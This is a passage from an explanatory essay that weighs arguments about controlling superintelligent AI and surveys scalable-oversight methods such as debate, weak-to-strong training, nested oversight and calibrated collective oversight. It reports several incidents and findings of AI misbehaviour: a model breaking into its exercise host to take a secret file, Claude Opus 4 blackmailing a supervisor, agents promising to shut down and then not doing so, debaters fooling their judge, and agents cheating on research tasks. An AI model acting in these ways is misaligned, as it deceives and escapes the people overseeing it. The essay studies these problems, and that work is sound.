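A developer also doesn't need a verdict on every program. A checker could answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and the developer could run only the programs it passes as safe. Such a checker could avoid all errors by always answering "don't know", but then it would be useless. Its practical value depends on how many useful programs it could pass without ever being wrong.

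Alfonseca and colleagues liken containment to the busy beaver problem, which asks which program of a given size writes the most symbols before it halts. That problem is also undecidable in general, and in 2016 there were still about 40 tiny five-state programs that nobody had managed to analyze. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a machine-checked proof, which confirmed that the leading candidate, found in 1989, was the true champion. A limited class of programs can therefore be settled even when the general problem is undecidable, although this one took 35 years.

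*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever break its safety rules, but shows that checking this over a fixed, finite period is feasible.

Running only verified systems would still be very difficult. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, has worked for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues object that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to take in the state of the world, which rules out those restrictions. The developer would also need to define harm precisely and apply that definition to billions of learned parameters. A proof covers only the version of the system that somebody checked, so it could stop applying if the system learned more. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre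 accepts that gradually expanding the capability of formally verified systems might in theory lead to a controlled superintelligence, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how companies now work.

Progress in 2026 has strengthened the case for verification, because AI systems that can prove hard theorems make proofs easier to write. These systems have helped much less with defining harm. The computability argument does not show that control is impossible, but a developer who answers it with verification still has to solve a very large engineering problem.

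### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that none of four kinds of control gives people both control and safety. He illustrates the four kinds with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. He also criticizes researchers for trying to solve the control problem before anyone has shown that it can be solved.

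| Kind of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | Literal obedience is unsafe, and no system can obey the order "Disobey!" |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place | Trades some control for some safety and guarantees neither |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop | Makes the same trade, with more left to the machine |
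| Delegated | Drives to the gym unasked, because the passenger could use a workout | The machine is in charge |

His last premise is that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake. He concludes that the problem has no solution, since no kind of control guarantees both properties.

The "Disobey!" paradox is a weak argument. A soldier can't obey that order either, and armies still control their soldiers. A system that said the order made no sense and waited for another would still be under control in any sense that matters. The trade-off in the middle of the table is real but often mild. A car that pulls over at the first safe place has followed the order and kept its passenger safe. Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who point out that designers choose a system's goals. In their view, greater intelligence is no threat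 as long as the system strives only to help people achieve their own goals.

The remaining argument requires safety to be certain, a standard that no bridge or airliner meets. Yampolskiy has a point about irreversible failures, because small risks accumulate. If the chance of such a failure is p each year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of getting through a century is 37 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent a year, and 99 per cent if it is 0.01 per cent a year. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the chance of ever failing is only about 18 per cent. Partial safety can therefore mean anything from probable ruin to a small risk, and treating all of it as failure ignores most of what research could achieve.

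Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields. One is that a regulator that gets information about disturbances only from its own errors can never be perfect, because the smaller its errors are, the less information it gets. But an ordinary thermostat is a regulator of this kind, and it works. These results rule out perfect control, which engineers have never had over any system.

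### Aguirre's three arguments

Aguirre's case is stronger because he doesn't assume that control must be perfect. His first argument is that control is adversarial. People impose limits, and a system with its own goals has reasons to get round them. Because the system is also faster and better at strategy, he concludes that people would lose whatever constraints they began with.

MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* describes a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave its o1 model, in which one of the target servers had failed to start. The model found a flaw that let it into the program hosting the exercise, and got the secret file from there. Nobody had thought to block that route, and a superintelligence would presumably find many more that its overseers had missed.

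The argument that a superintelligence would win a contest with people assumes that its goals conflict with theirs. Developers also get to act first. They choose the system's training, can copy and restart it, and decide what it can access. A large enough head start can offset a gap in ability, as when a weak chess player beats a grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks. But the necessary head start grows with the gap, and nobody knows how large it would have to be against a superintelligence. The argument is therefore strong against relying on confinement alone, but weaker against control that begins by shaping the system's goals.

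Aguirre's second argument would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth the speed of everyone else in the company, so the staff live through almost a year between the executive's weekly meetings. Even if they are all loyal, the executive's instructions are out of date before anybody receives them.

*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of a longer essay, compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors, even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted. The chapter supports this with the law of requisite variety, which it states roughly as the rule that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. It says the conclusion "approaches a mathematical fact". A footnote explains the word "approaches"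 partly by the formal results having had less scrutiny than those in pure mathematics, and partly by the hope that a very carefully built system could have provable safety properties.

The law itself requires less than Aguirre's version does. Suppose that, for any given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. A controller with 10 responses then can't reduce the outcomes of 1,000 disturbances to fewer than 100. But if many disturbances lead to the same outcome, far fewer responses are enough. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm with one switch, though the room contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air. Likewise, people don't need a separate response to each of a superintelligence's thoughts if they can control the few outcomes they care about.

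Stopping the system is an outcome of this simple kind, but preventing all harm isn't, because harm takes many forms and the overseer may fail to recognise some of them. Speed is easier to deal with, at least in principle. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast for people to follow, and an operator could likewise make an AI system wait for approval. But the operator would then lose much of the advantage of a fast system, and a rival might not impose the same delay.

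Aguirre's third argument concerns institutions. As in gradual disempowerment, competition leads even people who would rather keep control to hand it over to avoid falling behind. Eventually, an executive's job consists of approving what the AI system recommends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to states. At most one country could win a race to superintelligence, the race could encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and humanity as a whole could lose control of AI.

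Incentives can change, however, and Aguirre gives an example himself. Near the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals after realising that nuclear winter would ruin an attacker even if nobody struck back. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the computing power that developers may use, which he thinks governments could enforce because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes checks and balances, under which four kinds of actor in society limit one another's power. That may work well for AI systems about as powerful as a large company, but checks and balances work only if no party can overpower the rest.

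MIRI reports that by 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all voiced support for a coordinated halt to the race. But all three have kept building, which is what Aguirre's argument predicts for companies without a binding agreement. His third argument is the most convincing of the three as a forecast, but it is a claim about what people will probably do, and it could be false if governments acted.

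### One attempt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that developers won't be able to learn from a failure to control an AI strong enough to take over. Developers can learn by trial and error only from weaker systems, whose failures they survive. Such an AI has an option that earlier systems lacked, and if control fails then, nobody will be able to correct it. Developers therefore need methods that work the first time, on a kind of system they have never been able to test. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the wider school of thought, which holds that if people activate a superintelligence before solving alignment, they could never regain control of it or change its goals.

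Ordinary testing can't rule out a loss of control. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. But this holds only if the tests resemble the situations the system will face, and nobody can responsibly test an AI system by giving it a real chance to seize power.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation and found that none gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the laboratory. They think responsible research may never be able to provide such grounds for the most dangerous properties.

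The problem is worse if a model can tell a test from real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed its supervisor far more often when it stated that the situation was real. That result suggests that models can do this, but Uuk and colleagues rated the claim "weakly implausible" for models available up to mid-2025, largely because the best-designed study found that models failed tests of this ability. The rating would have reversed if they had scored the studies more generously.

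The weakest premise is that the first serious failure would be total. AI systems are likely to pass through a stage at which they can attempt something dangerous but not succeed, and a failed attempt would warn everyone and give researchers something to study. People have also succeeded at difficult projects on the first try, as NASA did with the Moon landing after rehearsing nearly every part of the journey on earlier flights. But rehearsals would be less reliable for AI, because a capable system that planned to take over would have every reason to behave well and wait until it could win.

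Yudkowsky doesn't think control is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that he would feel very relaxed if humanity had 200 years to work on the problem and faced no penalty for failing. He is pessimistic about solving it under a deadline and without retries. This worry is more serious than either impossibility claim because the reply to it depends on dangerous systems failing visibly before they can succeed.

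### Whether AI is easy to control

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the opposite case in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Their main premise is that developers have far more direct access to an AI system than anyone has to a person. Parents and governments can influence people only through words, rewards and punishments, whereas developers can adjust every number in a model, run the same test thousands of times and discard any version they dislike.

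Belrose and Pope argue that training works without developers understanding all of a model's numbers, because the algorithm changes whichever numbers will improve the model's score. If part of a model were used for secret plotting, training would tend to dismantle it and use those numbers to improve the score. They also expect models to learn human values early, since children do so within a few years, and they think each controllable generation of AI can help control the next.

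However, training acts on behaviour that developers score. A model with an unwanted goal may infer that it has to score well for now. It would then get the same score as a model with the intended goal, so training would do little to favour one over the other. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a short response from the same period, adds that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. Researchers may eventually close that gap, but perhaps only after somebody has built a dangerous system.

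Having access to a model's weights has not been enough to control it so far. xAI had all the weights of its chatbot Grok in 2025, when it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. As MIRI recounts, Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made a series of antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that adjusting the model's instructions had not worked and that the problem lay in the underlying model.

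The shutdown experiments of 2026 partly support Belrose and Pope, since Google's newer model showed far less self-preservation than its older one. But the agents also promised to comply and then didn't. This weakens Belrose and Pope's larger claim, because a developer can train away only the misbehaviour that somebody notices.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without solving alignment first. They view AI as transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and they distinguish a system's capability from its power. A system can do harm only if it has power over something, such as a bank account or a factory. People decide how much of that power to grant, and they may take decades to grant it in fields where safety matters. Meanwhile, companies can control AI with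 familiar methods, such as restricted permissions, audits and fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's capability may grow quickly while its power remains limited.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal. AI may spread slowly at first, as electricity did, and still end up very different from it. The most useful evidence is how quickly organisations are handing power to AI, and in 2026 that evidence was mixed.

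The economic side of the argument held up reasonably well. In their newsletter in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI was affecting the American labour market slowly. Growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. But Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. The same is true of an AI system that escapes its operators' limits.

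The argument is weaker inside AI companies, which would probably be the first to build a superintelligence. A company that uses AI in its own research doesn't have to persuade customers or wait for a regulator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from asking chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that sometimes write entire files. It warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of losing control.

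Kapoor and Narayanan have also updated their view of what agents can do. When Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92, they criticised the company for not releasing the code, the logs or the prompt, which ran to thousands of lines. They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Letting agents work unsupervised for long periods gives them power, and companies are doing this within months of the capability appearing. Restricting permissions remains sensible, but events in 2026 have made it harder to believe that companies will restrict them simply because institutions move slowly.

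### Whether there is time for correction

The most hopeful reply to all of these arguments is that capability may rise slowly enough for people to notice failures and fix them. This depends on how fast AI improves compared with how long a fix takes. Suppose researchers discover a serious flaw and need a year to correct it. If capability, however one measures it, doubles every two years, the systems in use when the fix is ready will be about 1.4 times as capable as the one the researchers studied. If it doubles every four months, those systems will be eight times as capable, and the fix may no longer work.

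Aguirre expects the gap to open quickly, because even modestly superhuman systems would have several ways to improve themselves. The counterargument is that experiments take time and chips take years to design and manufacture, so a faster researcher doesn't speed up everything equally. But the assumption of slow progress becomes harder to defend as AI does more of the work of building its successors, and events in 2026 have weakened this reply more than any other.

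AI could speed up safety research too, but only if companies choose to use it that way. Uuk and colleagues note that capabilities research has orders of magnitude more funding than safety research and faces fewer obstacles. They conclude that safety work is unlikely to keep pace without deliberate intervention. They judge loss of control overall to be "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. Their evidence stops at models from mid-2025, so it reveals little about how the models of late 2026 would behave.

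The claim that controlling a superintelligence is an unsolved problem is much less controversial. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's work on the problem, wrote that the company had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI (quoted by MIRI). They expected existing methods to fail because people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

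## Methods for supervising work the supervisor cannot judge

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let a weaker overseer reliably train and judge a stronger system. Training on ratings stops working once the rater can't judge the answers, so most proposals give the overseer help from AI, for instance by having one system look for mistakes in another's work. Separate research aims to contain untrusted systems so that they can do little harm even if they try.

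Nobody can test these methods on a superintelligence, so researchers have a weak model, or a person who doesn't know the subject, oversee a stronger model's work. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can measure how often the overseer goes wrong. A real overseer of a superintelligence would not have those answers to check against.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the best-studied method. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The developer trains both on the results of many debates. After training, a system can answer questions without an opponent.

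A debate can reduce a large question to a small one for the judge to settle. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only the point about passports. A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would branch into hundreds of considerations, but a debate follows a single line of argument. If both sides argue as well as they can, the line they end up on is evidence about all the others. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves at Go can still watch two professionals play and see who wins.

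All of this depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

They also worked out which questions debate would let a judge answer if the claim held. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a more powerful system proposes solutions and the judge only checks them, the two can handle the larger class NP. Each further round of argument and counterargument lets the judge answer harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes,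 such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob thinks her count is wrong. Alice must then say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice has to divide it again. After about 30 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one simple test instead of testing a billion numbers.

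Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge has to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit of a billion gates, that is only about 33 bits.

These theorems assume ideal debaters with as much computing power as they need. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". In their one experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose those pixels. Unlike the pixels, statements in a debate held in language can be false.

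### Arguments with a hidden mistake

Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out how a dishonest one could exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that Alice is lying about at least one range, but he loses the debate because he can't show which without factoring the number. Factoring such numbers is so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty.

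This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which arose unprompted in early experiments as well as in theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids it by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The judge needs to check only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. But Alice must still write every step, which for a large computer program would mean documenting how and why each part works. That would remove much of debate's appeal.

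*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for Bob to win without locating the mistake. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob states how probable he thinks each one is. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. They repeat this until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is proportional to its size.

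Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a mistake from everybody, including herself.

But Bob can use the same doubts against an honest Alice. If her argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and Bob gives each an independent 99 per cent chance, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ (lower is better) if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

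For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies favour it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For the argument with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, so the protocol saves little or nothing over checking every step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always win if she has a stable argument, and that a dishonest Alice will lose on average to a Bob with comparable computing power, even if her argument is unstable. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim, whether or not it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it could exclude a lot of correct work. The computing power that the proof allows Bob grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so a round can't have many.

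An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three researchers who joined the project found and repaired. They have since worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Under this protocol, Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to pursue.

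In the drug example, if Alice falsely says that two thirds of the studies are favourable, at least a quarter of those she relies on must be wrong, so checking one at random has at least a 25 per cent chance of catching her. If she says that 50 out of 99 are favourable, Bob might have to check all 50, and he can object to that instead. If the argument is five levels deep, with 99 subclaims under every claim, one pass from top to bottom has at least a 1 in 4⁵ chance of exposing a lie, or about 1 in 1,000, so 5,000 passes would almost certainly find it. Checking everything would mean examining 9.5 billion claims.

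In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does, whereas the 2025 version guaranteed good results only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that treats human judgement as a question-answering black box can do substantially better. But all of these theorems assume that the judge's verdicts on the simplest claims are true. They offer no protection if the judge is consistently wrong about something, and debaters trained to win have an incentive to find those errors.

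### Debate with real judges

The experiments have given mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had language models argue over questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were real. Debate helped both human judges and weaker models a great deal. It also beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy, as one would expect if lies are harder to defend than the truth.

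However, these judges lacked only the text. A superintelligence would know more than its overseer in other ways, and quoting a passage would not fix most of them. In later experiments, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and debate did not consistently beat a judge working alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, another could agree or object, and a weaker one judged. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the pairs that didn't improve, the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had responded. Further rounds of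 rebuttal after the first critique brought no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the first condition makes sense, since a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to contribute.

Human judges bring their own beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about obscure scientific and technological developments. The researchers designed the study so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy, but consultancy didn't. The results for AI judges were mixed.

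| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without or before debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People who had not read the story | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models that had not read the story | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People who were not experts | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

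Carro and colleagues take the human result as support for debate. It is a real improvement, but random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Pooling the judges' answers by a weighted vote did better, at 65.3 per cent. Letting judges talk to each other was riskier, because in panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

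It isn't settled whether people make better judges than AI models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates about COVID-19 improved people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. After the debates, AI judges instructed to imitate particular kinds of people reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which AI models tried to change people's minds. When people were unsure of their answer, the models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. Truth had an advantage only when people were already confident in it, and that advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. These conversations had no second model to object, as a debate would. But an overseer of superhuman work will usually be unsure, so any advantage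 for truth in a debate would have to come almost entirely from the opposing model's objections.

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, however, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a debater, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards rose while its answers got worse, and later in training nearly all its solutions included remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, these tricks did not become widespread, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

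The critic needed a word limit, though. Without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because length impressed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Because the problems had definite answers, the researchers could tell that the judge was being fooled, but this check isn't available for questions of value or strategy.

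### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Another approach is to leave the overseer unaided and study how much a strong model can learn from flawed supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model on labels produced by a much smaller one, including its mistakes. If the large model only copied those labels, it would do no better than the small one. But it has already learned a lot from its original training data, and imperfect labels may be enough to show it which of its abilities the task requires.

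Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student trained on weak labels − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, and the student scores 75 per cent when trained on the teacher's labels but would have scored 90 per cent when trained on correct ones, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only imitated its teacher would also score 60 per cent and recover none of it.

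When a model at about the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, plain training recovered roughly half of the performance gap between them on a range of language tasks. The figure rose to nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded the student for favouring its own confident answers over the teacher's. On the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, plain training recovered only about 10 per cent. The experiment was also easier than the real problem because the student's training data included a great deal of writing about these tasks, whereas people have written little about how to judge work that no human can do.

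Kenton and colleagues used a similar measure for debate. Their model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent with the weak judge alone, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent when it trained on correct answers. Debate recovered 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or 45 per cent. This isn't directly comparable with Burns's figures, because Kenton's baseline is the score of a strong model trained by a weak judge, while Burns's is the weak model's own score.

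Burns worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control a superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI researcher roughly as good as a human one and have it do much of the work. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

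Work on the plan continued after the team ended. In 2026 Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work on weak-to-strong training, using two small open models. Human researchers had spent a week on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent within days. However, some of them tried to cheat, for example by getting the answers without learning from the teacher, and their best method brought no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The agents did so well partly because a program could score every attempt. If AI systems do alignment research that can't be scored this way, people will have to judge it, which brings back the original problem of supervising work they cannot judge.

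### Chains of overseers

People could perhaps supervise a model slightly stronger than themselves, which, once they trust it, could supervise a stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight and try to calculate how often it would work.

The method uses the Elo rating from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning. A player rated E(G) beats one rated E(H) with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E(H) − E(G))/400)). Equally rated players each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time. Every model has a general rating, taken from a public website where people vote on models' answers. For each oversight game, it also has one rating as the Guard, which oversees, and one as Houdini,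 which tries to get round the Guard.

As a model's general ability grows, its skill at a game goes through three stages. At first it can't play at all, and small improvements in ability make no difference. Its skill then rises roughly in a straight line, and levels off once it plays perfectly, as in noughts and crosses. The slopes of the rising stage matter most, because if the Guard's skill rises faster than Houdini's, oversight gets easier as both become more capable.

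Engels and colleagues had language models play four games and then calculated the Guard's chances of beating an opponent 400 general points stronger, with the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
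| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping from its company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is far better than the other results, but barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by picking a side at random. The slopes are more encouraging. On one set of questions, better models made better judges but were no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender, though stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked and didn't hide them any better.

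A chain of supervision works only if every step succeeds. Five steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time give the whole chain a 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, chance of success. Ten smaller steps at 98 per cent give it 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent. The smaller steps do better because the failure rate per step fell to a fifth while the number of steps only doubled. If the failure rate had only halved, to 5 per cent, ten steps would give 60 per cent, barely better than five. Engels and colleagues find that more steps tend to help in games that favour the Guard. If Houdini would beat a Guard of equal general ability, each extra step is another game the Guard will probably lose, so a single step is best.

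Even an 82 per cent chance of success is low for a technology that might kill everyone. If a company had to repeat such a chain for each new generation of models, it would have less than an even chance of getting through four generations. The figures also come from a calculation that nobody has tested from end to end. The researchers measured single steps, using models instructed to play roles, and assumed that the steps fail independently. But in a real chain, a model that fooled its overseer would go on to oversee the next model, and a blind spot shared by the whole family of models could persist through every step.

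### Many weak overseers and a safe default

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, supervise a system's actions while it works, and don't try to change what it has learned. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, needs an action that is known to be safe, such as doing nothing or asking a person. The main agent proposes several actions and scores each by its own lights. A group of weaker overseers then scores them too. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between the score they give it and the score they give the safe action:

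penalty(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(safe)| + |q₂(a) − q₂(safe)| + …

The system takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λ × penalty(a), where U is the main agent's score and λ is the conservatism parameter. The overseers have no influence when λ = 0, and the system always takes the safe action when λ is large enough.

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the method adjusts it after every action. The operator chooses an acceptable rate of harmful actions, α. The new λ is the old one plus η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5 per cent and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to undo the extra caution caused by one harmful action.

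Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm can't exceed α by more than a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t actions. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It does depend on several assumptions:

- the safe action really does no harm;
- the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the safe one at least slightly;
- somebody finds out after each action whether it was harmful.

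The guarantee is weaker but still holds when reports of harm are late or noisy, as long as the delay has a limit and the noise isn't biased.

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten calls to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers, each seeing the fix and four random files from the project. Without oversight, the system chose a sabotaged fix in 55 per cent of cases and solved 29 per cent of the problems. With a sabotage target of 5 per cent, the rate fell to 5.0 per cent, but the system solved only 14.3 per cent of the problems, slightly more than the 12 per cent it solved by always taking the safe option. The trade-off was much milder in a text adventure game with ethical choices, where a target of 15 per cent cut violations from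 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without reducing reward.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet. In the experiment, the researchers knew which fixes contained a flaw because they had requested the flaws. An overseer who could tell which parts of a superintelligence's work were flawed would already have solved most of the problem. The guarantee also concerns a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati say it is less well suited to very rare catastrophes. If one harmful action in a thousand disables the overseers, the system can stay well below a 5 per cent target until that action occurs, and λ won't rise afterwards. The method is a sensible way to limit frequent, recoverable harm, but not to prevent a takeover.

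### What companies use

Leading AI companies don't seem to rely on any of these protocols. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is no documented case of one using them in production. This is weak evidence, because it is one sentence in a paper about something else and companies publish little about how they train their models. Li and colleagues also point to at least one near-exception, a 2025 project in which Zhihong Shao and colleagues trained a model for mathematical proofs on a large scale. Their method was much like debate, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism. Google DeepMind trained a capable model by debate in its August 2026 work, but as an experiment. The claim therefore looks right for the general-purpose assistants that companies sell, but too strong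 for every large training run.

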